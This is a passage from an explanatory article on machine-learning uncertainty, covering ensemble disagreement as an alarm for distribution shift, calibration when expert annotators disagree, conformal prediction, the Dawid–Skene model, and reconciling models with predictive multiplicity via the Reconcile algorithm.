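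There is no general proof that the two lines coincide. Baek and colleagues found that for other types of model, such as random forests, accuracy still followed the line but agreement followed a different one. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither linear relation holds under every kind of shift. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which adapts the method to large pretrained models, lists a question-answering dataset as another case where the linear relation for accuracy fails.

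Agreement-based estimates fail in a more worrying way when networks rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the estimates are then systematically too high. Suppose most training photographs of cows show them on grass. Two networks that rely on the grass may give a cow on a beach the same wrong label, and their agreement would raise the estimate of their accuracy.

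Comparing two networks' whole forecasts instead of just their top labels uses more information. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, tried several divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. One is the Hellinger distance, √(½ Σₖ(√pₖ − √qₖ)²), where p and q are the two forecasts. It is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for forecasts that share no possible outcome. Two networks that put the chance of "yes" at 99% and 60% choose the same label, but their Hellinger distance is 0.41.

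The Hellinger distance gave the most accurate estimates of error for 17 of the 22 CIFAR corruptions with strong linear relations. Across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, including those with weak relations, comparing top labels did better, with a median relative error of 8% against 10% for the Hellinger distance. The paper defines error separately for each divergence, so the Hellinger distance may not be better at predicting ordinary accuracy.

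For every measure, the linear relation weakened as calibration error grew. The method does not assume calibration, but in these tests it worked best where calibration was good. Schirmer and colleagues also found that a measure can detect a shift well but estimate the resulting error poorly. A symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence was the best measure at recognizing corrupted CIFAR-100 images but gave the least accurate error estimates.

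### A changing climate

To serve as an alarm, disagreement should rise when the error rate does, but it need not equal the error rate. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* gives a favourable example from El Niño forecasting. McAfee and Barnes used climate simulations from 1850 to 2100, with continued warming in the later decades. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, on data up to 1949, 2024 and 2098 respectively. Each network used three months of ocean temperature, heat content and wind data to forecast which of four states, from La Niña to El Niño, the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months.

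On simulations held out from training, the forecasts began to get worse in the early to mid-21st century. The variance between members also rose, starting around 2040. Both changes were larger in the two ensembles trained without data from the later climate. But the members' average entropy fell slightly for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, so individual networks became more confident as their forecasts got worse.

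This differs from Abe and colleagues' experiments with photographs, where the spread mostly followed the members' own uncertainty. In the long-range El Niño forecasts, the two moved in opposite directions, so the spread indicated a problem that a single network's entropy would not have shown. One possible reason is that these forecasts are uncertain even in a familiar climate, which leaves room for a network to become too confident.

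The spread was less useful for judging how bad the errors would be. Forecasts that started from La Niña conditions deteriorated most, but disagreement rose by similar amounts for all starting conditions. McAfee and Barnes also warn that disagreement cannot reveal a shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

### A slippery floor

*Nothing to Disagree About* shows what can happen when the rules linking inputs to outcomes change, using a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. A fixed image encoder turns each camera frame into a set of numbers. A trained predictor then predicts the next frame's numbers from the last three frames, the robot's actions, and the position and velocity of its pusher. Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors and measured how much the predictions differed.

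The researchers compared 200 pairs of runs for each change. Both runs in a pair had the same starting position and actions, but they altered the simulated world partway through one run. The physical error is the distance between the block's predicted and actual positions. The observed prediction error is the difference between the predicted frame and the observed frame. The table gives the ratio of each quantity to its value in the unaltered run.

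| Change | Physical error | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block, at the moment it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions got much worse while the predictors agreed more. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unaltered runs went off in only 2% of these runs. The shove could not affect disagreement at first, because it had not yet appeared in the predictors' input. Once it appeared, two steps later, disagreement fell to 0.74 times its normal level. The largest rise, to 1.13 times the normal level, came from a change in lighting that did not affect the physics.

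In normal runs, disagreement was higher when the block moved more. This relationship cannot explain the drop in disagreement on the slippery floor, because the block slid further there. When Khan and Šiljak compared only moments with similar amounts of movement, disagreement fell even more.

The encoded frames contained evidence of the change. A separate classifier could pick out the slippery run 77% of the time when given one window of frames from it and one from a normal run. To test whether the predictors used this evidence, the researchers replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. Prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from another run raised the error by between 6% and 65% and disagreement by about a quarter. The predictors therefore used what was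 in the earlier frames but almost ignored how the block had moved between them.

The reason is in their training data, where the block moved only while the robot was pushing it and friction never varied. The current frame and the robot's action were therefore nearly enough to predict the next frame. Learning to use the block's motion, which is what reveals a slippery floor, would have improved the predictions only slightly.

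Adding more predictors of the same kind would not help, because they would ignore the same evidence. Khan and Šiljak expect a more varied ensemble to fail too unless some members learned to use the motion. They suggest training on varied friction, which would probably fix this case, but the next change might involve something else that was constant in training. The observed prediction error did respond because it compares the prediction with the next frame, which shows when the block has slid further than predicted, even if no predictor can recognize a slippery floor.

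This alternative requires the robot to act before it can measure the error, so it cannot use the measurement to choose between plans it has only simulated. In medicine, the equivalent of the next frame is the biopsy result, which could take months.

The experiment covers one simulated task, and the three predictors received only about 5% of the training steps of the publicly released model they copied. The released model also ignored the block's motion, so short training does not fully explain why the predictors did. The result shows that disagreement can decrease while errors nearly triple, but not that disagreement fails to signal errors in every robot.

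### Far from the training data

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found a similar limit in networks that predict the movements of a simulated running cheetah. Five predictors shared a fixed image encoder. When a controller trained for the task chose the cheetah's actions, keeping it near familiar situations, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up, the correlation weakened as either the starting situations or the planned actions became less familiar.

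One remedy is to add a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. Vakalis gave this distance and disagreement equal weight, which slightly improved the ranking of errors for the five predictors. For two other types of model, the same formula lowered the rank correlation with error, from 0.78 to 0.76 for one and from 0.42 to 0.39 for the other. These losses are small and come from a single task, but they show that a correction tuned on one type of model needs new tests before use on another.

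### Choosing which cases to check

Disagreement could also help people decide which predictions to check. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, consider reviewers who can inspect only 10% of the videos that a set of deepfake detectors has classified. They compare ranking the videos by the entropy of the averaged forecast with ranking them by the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement. Their evidence comes from theory and simulated detectors, not trained ones.

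In all 40 main settings, with 3 to 50 detectors, ordering cases by disagreement caught fewer errors than ordering them by entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Disagreement can be high when every detector favors the same label but some are much more confident than others. The averaged forecast may then be clear and correct, and checking it uses up a place in the queue without catching an error. Entropy prioritizes cases where the average is close to even.

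More detectors do not solve this problem. In the theoretical model, each detector's raw score combines evidence about the true label, an ambiguity that affects all detectors equally, and noise of its own. The shared ambiguity has standard deviation s. The individual noise has standard deviation τ₀ in ordinary cases and a larger one, τ₁, in shifted cases. If we classify by the average score of M detectors, knowing which type of case we have can change the probability of error, for a given average score, by at most

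0.23(τ₁² − τ₀²)/(Ms²)

With s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, this limit is 22 percentage points for three detectors but 1.3 points for fifty. A larger ensemble makes it easier to recognize shifted cases from the spread, but it also averages away the individual noise that made them riskier. The remaining errors come mostly from the shared ambiguity, which moves all the scores together and so does not affect the spread.

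The simulations classify by average probability instead of average score, so the limit does not strictly apply to them, though they show a similar pattern. They also leave out systematic mistakes that all detectors share. Entropy would be no better than disagreement at finding those mistakes, because an ensemble whose members are all confidently wrong has both low entropy and low disagreement.

### When disagreement is a usable alarm

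Disagreement can reveal a change only if the change alters something the networks use and the networks respond to it differently. Developers can test this before deployment by introducing the changes they are worried about in a simulator or in recorded data, then checking whether disagreement rises along with the errors. The test should include harmless changes, such as different lighting, to show how many false alarms to expect. It cannot cover changes that nobody thought of, so low disagreement does not prove that conditions are normal. High disagreement is still a good reason to look more closely if doing so takes little effort.

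Reading the disagreement rate as an error rate requires some labels from the new conditions, though it may not take many. With labels for 100 randomly chosen sketches, the networks trained on photographs would probably have shown an error rate between about 63% and 81%, far above the 25% that their disagreement suggested. A hospital could label a similar sample of scans after installing a scanner, then use disagreement to watch for changes until it labels the next sample. When outcomes arrive quickly, as they do for a robot or a daily weather forecast, monitoring the prediction errors themselves is safer.

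## Calibration when experts disagree about the label

Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, so they need a correct label for every case. When experts disagree about a case, researchers usually keep the label that most of them chose and discard the other votes. If six of ten dermatologists call a mole benign and four call it melanoma, the dataset contains only "benign", just as it would if all ten had agreed. If a model is calibrated to such labels, its confidence is the probability that its answer matches the majority label. A patient may misread "95% benign" as meaning that 95% of dermatologists would agree, or that there is a 95% chance that the mole is harmless.

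### A temperature fitted to voted labels

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare a model's confidence with the annotator distribution, the share of labellers who would give each label to a case. They draw one label for each case at random, in proportion to the votes, and compute the ECE as usual. They repeat this 100 times and average the results.

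Their simplest example has three clusters of points, and all annotators agree about the outer two. In the middle cluster, 70% choose one label and 30% choose another, so the voted label is always the first. The researchers trained a small network on voted labels, then fitted three standard corrections, also to voted labels. Two of these were Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts each class's raw score, and histogram binning, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level.

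| Correction | ECE against voted labels | ECE against the annotator distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

In the middle cluster, the network nearly always predicts the voted label, so raising its confidence towards 100% improves its calibration against the votes. But only 70% of annotators would choose that label, so a nearly certain forecast is overconfident by almost 30 percentage points. If a third of the points lie in the middle cluster, this alone produces an ECE of about 10%. Someone who checked only the voted labels would think the corrections had worked.

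Temperature scaling raised the network's confidence because the fitted temperature was 0.62. To see why voted labels lead to such low temperatures, suppose a network gives the majority label a probability of 90% on a group of cases where only 70% of annotators choose it. With voted labels, the log loss on each case is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the majority label. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 100%, so lowering the temperature always reduces it. With individual labels, the average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 70%. If there are only two labels, a temperature of 2.6 lowers p from 90% to 70%.

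In most datasets, the network also makes confident mistakes, which raise the fitted temperature, so it can still be above one. Tao and colleagues prove that ambiguous cases still make the fitted temperature lower than the one that suits the annotator distribution, as long as the network is more confident in the majority label than the annotators' votes justify. For one network that classifies small photographs, the fitted temperature was 2.03, while the temperature that suited the annotator distribution was 3.18. After ordinary temperature scaling, the remaining error was largest on the cases that divided annotators most.

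A more flexible correction does not help if it still uses voted labels. Tao and colleagues tried one that adjusts every class's score using the scores of all the others, and it had a higher ECE than temperature scaling in seven of eight tests.

### Fitting to individual labels

The remedy is to leave the network unchanged and choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss over all the annotators' labels. One label per case is enough if it comes from a randomly chosen annotator, because the loss on a random label equals, on average, the loss over all the labels. Among 1,000 cases that split annotators 70 to 30, about 300 will have the minority label, so the disagreement appears across cases instead of within each one. A hospital could calibrate a model to its doctors' opinions with one opinion per case if it assigns the doctors at random and does not change their labels to match a consensus.

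Tao and colleagues tested this on four datasets, with two networks for each. CIFAR-10H contains people's labels for small photographs of animals and vehicles, and ChaosNLI contains judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin lesions. The table gives the ECE against the annotator distribution for one network per dataset, after fitting the temperature to different labels.

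| Dataset | Disagreement | Voted labels | All individual labels | One random label per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Real, about 51 people per image | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI | Real, 100 people per example | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| ISIC 2019 | Synthetic, 9 simulated dermatologists | 18.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| DermaMNIST | Synthetic, 5 simulated annotators | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

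On the two datasets with real disagreement, neither of which involves medical experts, using individual labels cut the ECE by about two-thirds. For the skin images, the researchers simulated experts from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each condition with the others. Every ISIC image with the recorded label "melanoma" had a 73% chance of getting that label from a simulated dermatologist and a 14% chance of being called a mole, whether it was a textbook example or a borderline one. The medical results therefore show that the correction works on this kind of simulated disagreement, but not how well it would work on disagreement among real doctors.

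Tao and colleagues also tried to correct the temperature when only voted labels are available. If the network gives the voted label a probability of 80% on average, they assume that the remaining 20% reflects disagreement and spread it evenly over all the labels. This worked about as well as using individual labels on the networks in the table, though slightly worse on ChaosNLI. But for a second network on ISIC, it reduced the ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%, because that network's confidence poorly reflected how much the annotators disagreed.

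*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that ECE is not well defined without a single correct label, and proposes comparing forecasts with human judgments case by case. Tao and colleagues keep ECE because a user will often see just one expert's label, which they imitate with random draws. But ECE can be low even when a model is miscalibrated, because underconfidence on clear cases can cancel overconfidence on cases where experts disagree.

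In Tao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10H, the method with the lowest ECE (0.7%) had a worse Brier score against the vote shares than temperature scaling with voted labels (0.115 versus 0.112). It is therefore safer to choose a correction using a proper score against the whole annotator distribution.

One can also use the votes in training. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on either vote shares, known as soft labels, or voted labels. Compared with voted labels, soft labels reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between forecasts and votes by 32% on ambiguous photographs, 16% on judgments of politeness and 13% on ChaosNLI. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the forecasts and the entropy of the votes rose from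 0.13 to 0.28, so even the classifiers trained on soft labels only weakly predicted which sentences would divide people.

### Sets of labels with a coverage guarantee

A model can give a set of labels that is likely to contain the right one, instead of a single label with a probability. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the right label at least, say, 90% of the time, however inaccurate the model is.

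Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled cases that it did not use for training. It records the probability that the model gave to the correct label in each case and finds the tenth lowest. If that is 4%, the set for a new patient consists of every condition to which the model gives at least 4%. If the new patient comes from the same population, the probability for their correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its sets are larger.

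The 90% is an average over patients, so coverage may be lower for a rare disease or a particular group. Distribution shift can break the guarantee, because new patients' probabilities may tend to rank lower than earlier patients'. The guarantee also applies only to the kind of label used to set the threshold.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, tested what happens when the label comes from a vote. They used photographs of skin problems from 1,949 cases, with 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist had ranked the conditions that seemed plausible. The researchers gave a condition one point for each first-place ranking, half a point for each second place and so on, then rescaled the totals to add up to 100%. If one doctor ranks eczema first and psoriasis second and another names only psoriasis, eczema gets 40% and psoriasis 60%.

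They first set the threshold so that 73% of the sets would contain the top-scoring condition. These sets covered only 62% of the experts' opinion, measured by adding up the shares of the conditions in each set. Some sets left out melanoma even though experts had listed it.

Their remedy resembles the one for temperature scaling. For each calibration case, they drew ten labels at random, weighting each by its share of expert opinion, and used these to set the threshold. Coverage of expert opinion rose to the 73% target, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The larger sets are less convenient, but they reflect disagreement that the smaller ones left out.

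With one random label per case, the usual guarantee holds. With several labels per case, the only proven guarantee is that the sets miss at most twice as often as intended, so a 73% target guarantees coverage of at least 46%. Actual coverage was close to the target, and setting aside some calibration cases for an extra correction brings the guarantee close to it too.

The shares also depend on the scoring rule, which counts a second-place diagnosis half as much as a first-place one. Stutz and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the labels experts would give, combined by this rule, because they never observe the patient's actual condition.

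### One hidden label and fallible experts

Dawid and Skene took the opposite approach in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They assume that every case has one true label, which nobody observes, and that experts disagree because they make mistakes at different rates. Let eᵢ(k, a) be the probability that expert i gives label a when the true label is k. The algorithm estimates the true labels and the error rates from each other:

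1. Take the vote shares as a first guess at the probability of each true label in each case.
2. Using these probabilities, estimate how common each label is and how often each expert gives each label when another is true.
3. Recalculate each case by Bayes' rule. If label k has frequency πₖ and expert i gave label aᵢ, the probability that k is true is proportional to πₖ Πᵢ eᵢ(k, aᵢ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

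Suppose half of all patients are ill. One doctor is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. If the first doctor diagnoses an illness and the other two do not, the majority label is "healthy". Step 3 instead compares 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for "ill" with 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for "healthy", which gives an 89% chance of illness.

The algorithm can thus estimate each expert's reliability without seeing any outcomes, but it assumes that the experts' errors are independent given the true label. If most of them mistake an unusual form of melanoma for a mole, it will tend to accept their answer and rate the few who recognized the melanoma as less reliable.

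The assumption of a single true label matters most in ambiguous cases. Suppose again that eight of ten content moderators find a joke insulting, each has an error rate of 20%, and insulting and harmless jokes are equally common. The algorithm then gives odds of 4⁸ to 4², or 4,096 to 1, that the joke is insulting. With 100 moderators split in the same proportion, the odds would be 4⁶⁰ to 1, although opinion would be just as divided.

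Tao and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's model to simulate dermatologists for ISIC. Each image has one recorded label, and the simulated experts disagree with it at fixed rates. A network that recognized every melanoma and gave it a probability of 100% would always match the recorded diagnosis, but it would be overconfident by 27 percentage points on those images when measured against the simulated opinions. Whether this is a fault depends on what the forecast is for.

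### Opinion and disease

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target and not a noisy measurement of something else. This is persuasive for politeness, where the model should predict people's judgments. But a skin lesion either is a melanoma or is not, and a pathologist can usually find out by examining a tissue sample.

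Suppose 40% of dermatologists would call lesions of a certain appearance melanoma, and biopsies find melanoma in 10% of these lesions. No correction can calibrate a single forecast to both expert opinion, which requires 40%, and disease, which requires 10%.

The share of experts who vote for a disease can differ from the chance that the patient has it, even when every expert is competent, because a diagnosis also reflects how harmful a mistake would be. Missing a melanoma is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, so a doctor may call a lesion suspicious while thinking it is probably harmless. In breast screening, a vote to recall a woman is a decision to do more tests, which can be sensible even if cancer is unlikely.

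Scoring experts against a majority label obscures this difference. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three radiologists with the majority view of five others on 500 chest X-rays. The three matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, and 63% of the time when the five split three to two. That 63% is close to the 60% expected if the three were as likely to choose the majority label as the original five. The lower score is not evidence that they missed more disease. Having a senior doctor break ties would not establish the correct label because, as Elangovan and colleagues point out, that doctor's label is one more opinion.

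Two data sets allow a better test because later examinations or follow-up had established the correct diagnoses. In one, 102 radiologists read mammograms and then, three to nine months later, unknowingly reread 46 or 58 of them. The typical radiologist changed about one diagnosis in five. In the other, 13 radiologists and chiropractors read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and the typical reader changed about one diagnosis in eight.

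The more the experts disagreed about an image, the less confident each was and the more likely each was to give a different answer the second time. This happened whether the majority was right or wrong, although the evidence was weaker for the spine X-rays, where the majority was seldom wrong. An expert's confidence and consistency therefore predicted well whether colleagues would agree, but they indicated the truth only because the majority was usually right.

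One possible explanation is the psychologist Asher Koriat's self-consistency model, in which an expert notices a few features of a case and chooses the diagnosis that most of them support. If each expert notices three features, and each feature has a 70% chance of pointing to the right diagnosis, 78% of experts will be right. If each feature instead has a 70% chance of pointing to the wrong diagnosis, 78% will be wrong, but the experts will be just as confident and agree just as often.

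All the repeated mammograms came from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years, yet some of these women had been recommended for recall by most radiologists. Radiologists can therefore agree strongly on a false alarm. Because none of the women had cancer, these images can't be used to estimate how often cancer accompanies a given share of votes for recall.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* that experts and neural networks often fail on the same images. They trained five network designs on ISIC 2019 and found 823 images that all five misclassified. If each network's errors had fallen at random, all five would have misclassified about three images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these 823 images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

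The dermatologists diagnosed 29.6% of the difficult images correctly, compared with 66.2% of the others. They also agreed with one another less on the difficult images, where their kappa fell from 0.456 to 0.275 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their kappa with the recorded labels fell much further, from 0.61 to 0.08. On the difficult images, they seem to have agreed with each other more than with the correct diagnosis, although the two kappas are not strictly comparable. They reached a majority diagnosis on 58 melanomas in the difficult set, and for 18 of them that diagnosis was a mole.

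Wrong labels probably do not explain this. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. Image quality explains part of it, since the dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too poor to diagnose. The photographs may contain too little information, and an in-person examination or a biopsy would provide more. For these patients, the annotator distribution accurately describes how experts interpret the photograph but is a poor guide to the disease.

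Whether a model is calibrated to doctors' opinions or to the disease itself also matters when conditions change. If a hospital hires dermatologists who are more cautious, its doctors will call a larger share of lesions melanoma, while the share that are melanomas stays the same. A model calibrated to the previous doctors' opinions then needs recalibrating, but one calibrated to biopsies does not. However, doctors mostly biopsy lesions that already look suspicious, so a model calibrated only on those lesions may overestimate the risk for the rest.

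A model should be calibrated to individual experts' labels if it is meant to predict how experts would judge a case, or if there is no correct answer beyond their judgments. If a patient needs to know the chance of disease, calibration requires outcomes for at least some representative cases. The experts' labels are still useful as evidence about the outcome, and a hospital can learn from past cases how often patients with each combination of labels had the disease.

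### Whether networks disagree where experts do

Hospitals rarely have several opinions on each new case, so it would be useful if disagreement between networks could stand in for disagreement between experts. *Bayesian approaches for Quantifying Clinicians' Variability in Medical Image Quantification* (2022) concluded that deep ensembles could approximate the variation among clinicians on three sets of medical images. The networks and clinicians outlined structures in the images, and the study compared how much each group's outlines varied in their overlap with the clinicians' consensus. But the two groups' overlap scores can vary by the same amount even when the groups disagree about different parts of the image.

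*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison using nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumors. By default, nnU-Net trains five networks, each on a different 80% of the data. Researchers often treat these as a deep ensemble, although the members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data. Of ten published studies that said they used deep ensembles, seven had used networks trained on different subsets.

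Kirscher and colleagues trained both kinds of ensemble on images that several experts had outlined. They measured calibration against the individual experts' outlines. They also measured how strongly the entropy of the ensemble's averaged forecast correlated with the experts' disagreement across each image.

| Images | Calibration error, different subsets | Calibration error, deep ensemble | Correlation with experts, different subsets | Correlation with experts, deep ensemble |
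|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scans, 5 experts | 19.3% | 16.7% | 0.544 | 0.545 |
| CT scans, 3 experts | 19.6% | 18.3% | 0.503 | 0.492 |
| Retinal photographs, 6 experts | 19.9% | 17.9% | 0.737 | 0.729 |

Deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets. Ensembles of networks trained on different subsets matched the experts' disagreement better on two of the datasets, but only by about 0.01. On images from other hospitals or unusual patients, neither kind of ensemble was consistently better.

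The correlations do not show that networks disagree with each other where experts do, because the entropy of the averaged forecast includes each network's own uncertainty as well as any disagreement between networks. Every network trained on all the experts' outlines for its images, so each could learn to give a disputed spot an intermediate probability.

A second measure, the distance between the set of networks' outlines and the set of experts' outlines, addresses the question more directly. Here too, the networks trained on different subsets were slightly closer to the experts, but the difference was statistically significant only for the retinal photographs. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that training on different data partly imitates variation between experts. The resemblance may not be reliable, because these networks differ in which patients they have seen, which is unrelated to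 how generously a doctor draws boundaries.

If networks do not reproduce expert disagreement, one can train them on it. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) use two ensembles. The first trains on a single label per case, and the variance between its members' predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second starts as a copy of the first and trains further on the experts' vote shares. Its average p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes", estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two estimates.

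Suppose two networks in the first ensemble assign "yes" probabilities of 96% and 92%. The variance between them is 0.0004 and their average p(1 − p) is 0.056, so an ordinary ensemble's estimated uncertainty would be low. If experts often split 70 to 30 on such cases, the second ensemble should learn to give "yes" a probability of 70%. Its p(1 − p) would then be 0.21, nearly four times as high.

The researchers tested whether this total identifies the first ensemble's mistakes. On images of blood tests, a randomly chosen mistake had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer 94% of the time, compared with 90% when both parts came from the first ensemble. On medical questions with only two expert opinions each, the figure rose from 71% to 73%. Using the experts' actual votes on each test question raised it to 82%, so the networks had learned only a small part of the information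 in those votes. The method also ordered uncertain areas better in retinal photographs, and slightly better in lung scans. *LEXU*, another method for medical images, also trains on expert disagreement and focuses on the regions where experts differ.

Some of this improvement may be circular. If the reference label comes from the same experts' votes, it is least reliable where they disagree, so a model's output is more likely to differ from it there, whatever the truth is. Expert disagreement would then predict a mismatch with the label, but not necessarily a medical error.

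The quality of the experts also mattered more than their number. On the blood tests, Khalin and colleagues ranked cases directly by the experts' votes and measured how far this ranking fell short of one that put every mistake first. The shortfall was 0.0024 with all six experts, 0.0025 with only the most accurate expert and 0.0066 with only the least accurate.

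## Using data to make disagreeing models agree

A hospital that knows how past cases turned out can look up the patients on whom two models disagreed, check which model was closer to the actual outcomes, and correct the other one, rather than just averaging their predictions.

### Equal accuracy, different risks

In 2019, English guidelines recommended a statin for patients whose ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke was at least 10%, as estimated by the QRISK2 model. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) calculated this risk in six ways, starting with QRISK2's variables and adding information at each step. All six versions had nearly the same Harrell's C, the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk falls ill first. It was between 0.86 and 0.87. Yet among women with a risk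 of 9% to 10% in the first version, the middle 95% had risks ranging from 4.4% to 16.3% in the last. Across the country, the choice of version could change whether about 3.8 million people qualified for a statin.

When several models are about equally accurate overall but give the same person different predictions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity or model multiplicity. Sometimes the cause is an identifiable fault. In Pate and colleagues' study, the largest source of variation was the calendar year. Rates of heart disease and stroke were falling by about 4% a year, or a third over a decade, and the first version of the model ignored this. Harrell's C depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it would not change if every predicted risk fell by a third.

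The University of Manchester's *revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients* describes a similar case. Of 223,815 patients with a QRISK risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that level with machine learning models. Many of those models underestimated risk because they could not account for patients who left the records early.

The number of equally good models is a poor guide to how many people their disagreements affect. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that many different models may make mostly the same predictions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that disagreement is concentrated in particular cases.

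### The Reconcile algorithm

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give a procedure for removing such disagreements, called Reconcile. The user chooses a margin ε, above which a difference between two predictions counts as a disagreement, and a share α of the population on which disagreement is tolerable. The procedure also needs cases with known outcomes that neither model trained on. It then works as follows:

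1. Find the cases on which the two predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of the total.
2. Split them into a group where the first model is higher and a group where the second is higher.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the observed frequency of the outcome.
4. Choose the group and model for which the squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is largest. Shift that model's predictions in that group by the gap, so that their average matches the observed frequency.
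5. Repeat with the corrected model.

The split in step 2 matters because differences in opposite directions can cancel. If the first model is 0.4 higher for half of the disputed cases and 0.4 lower for the other half, both models have the same average prediction, so comparing that average with the outcomes cannot distinguish them.

Suppose the first model predicts a higher risk than the second for 10% of people. In this group, the first model's predictions average 0.7 and the second's average 0.3, while 40% of the group fall ill. The first model is too high by 0.3 and the second is too low by 0.1, so Reconcile lowers the first model's predictions for the group by 0.3. This reduces the first model's Brier score over the whole population by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009.

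To see why, let f be a prediction, y the outcome and Δ the shift. The squared error changes from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², a reduction of 2Δ(y − f) − Δ². The algorithm chose Δ to be the average of y − f in the group, so the average reduction there is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Predictions outside the group stay the same, so if the group makes up a share μ of the population, the Brier score falls by μΔ².

If the models originally gave everyone in the group 0.7 and 0.3, they now give 0.4 and 0.3. They agree if the margin is 0.2, but if it is 0.05, the next round raises the second model's prediction to 0.4 as well. Averaging the original predictions would have given 0.5, which is as far from the observed frequency of 0.4 as the second model's prediction was. Pooling rules that use only the two predictions cannot identify 0.4 as the right value.

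For a new patient, the hospital runs both original models, then goes through the corrections in order, applying each one only if the predictions differ in the way that triggered it. The result may be a kind of model that ordinary training could not have produced. In Roth and colleagues' explanation of multiplicity, two decision trees can be equally good, and no decision tree of a given size can beat them, but their disagreement shows how to build a better model.

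### Why the process must stop

As long as the algorithm keeps running, the models disagree on at least a share α of the population, so one of the two groups contains at least α/2. In that group the models' averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the observed frequency. Correcting it lowers its Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. The published algorithm rounds each shift, which costs at most half of this improvement and leaves αε²/16. A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so if the models start with scores B₁ and B₂, the number of rounds T satisfies

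T ≤ (B₁ + B₂) · 16/(αε²)

With α = 5%, ε = 0.2 and two Brier scores of 0.2, the limit is 3,200 rounds.

When the algorithm stops, the models differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of the population. In practice, the algorithm runs on a sample, and the number of labelled cases it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α³ε²). Estimating a single frequency in a group that makes up a fraction α of the population takes about 1/(αε²) cases. With α = 5%, reconciliation needs about 400 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on how complex the models are or how much information they use about each person. Roth and colleagues also give a version that can reuse one labelled sample for a very large number of later challenges to a model.

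### Reconciliation in practice

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran Reconcile 4,517 times on five public datasets, which cover income, credit, reoffending, local crime rates and a US census survey. They chose pairs of models whose squared errors were within 0.05 of each other but whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. They trained the models on 60% of the data, reconciled them on another 20% and tested them on the rest.

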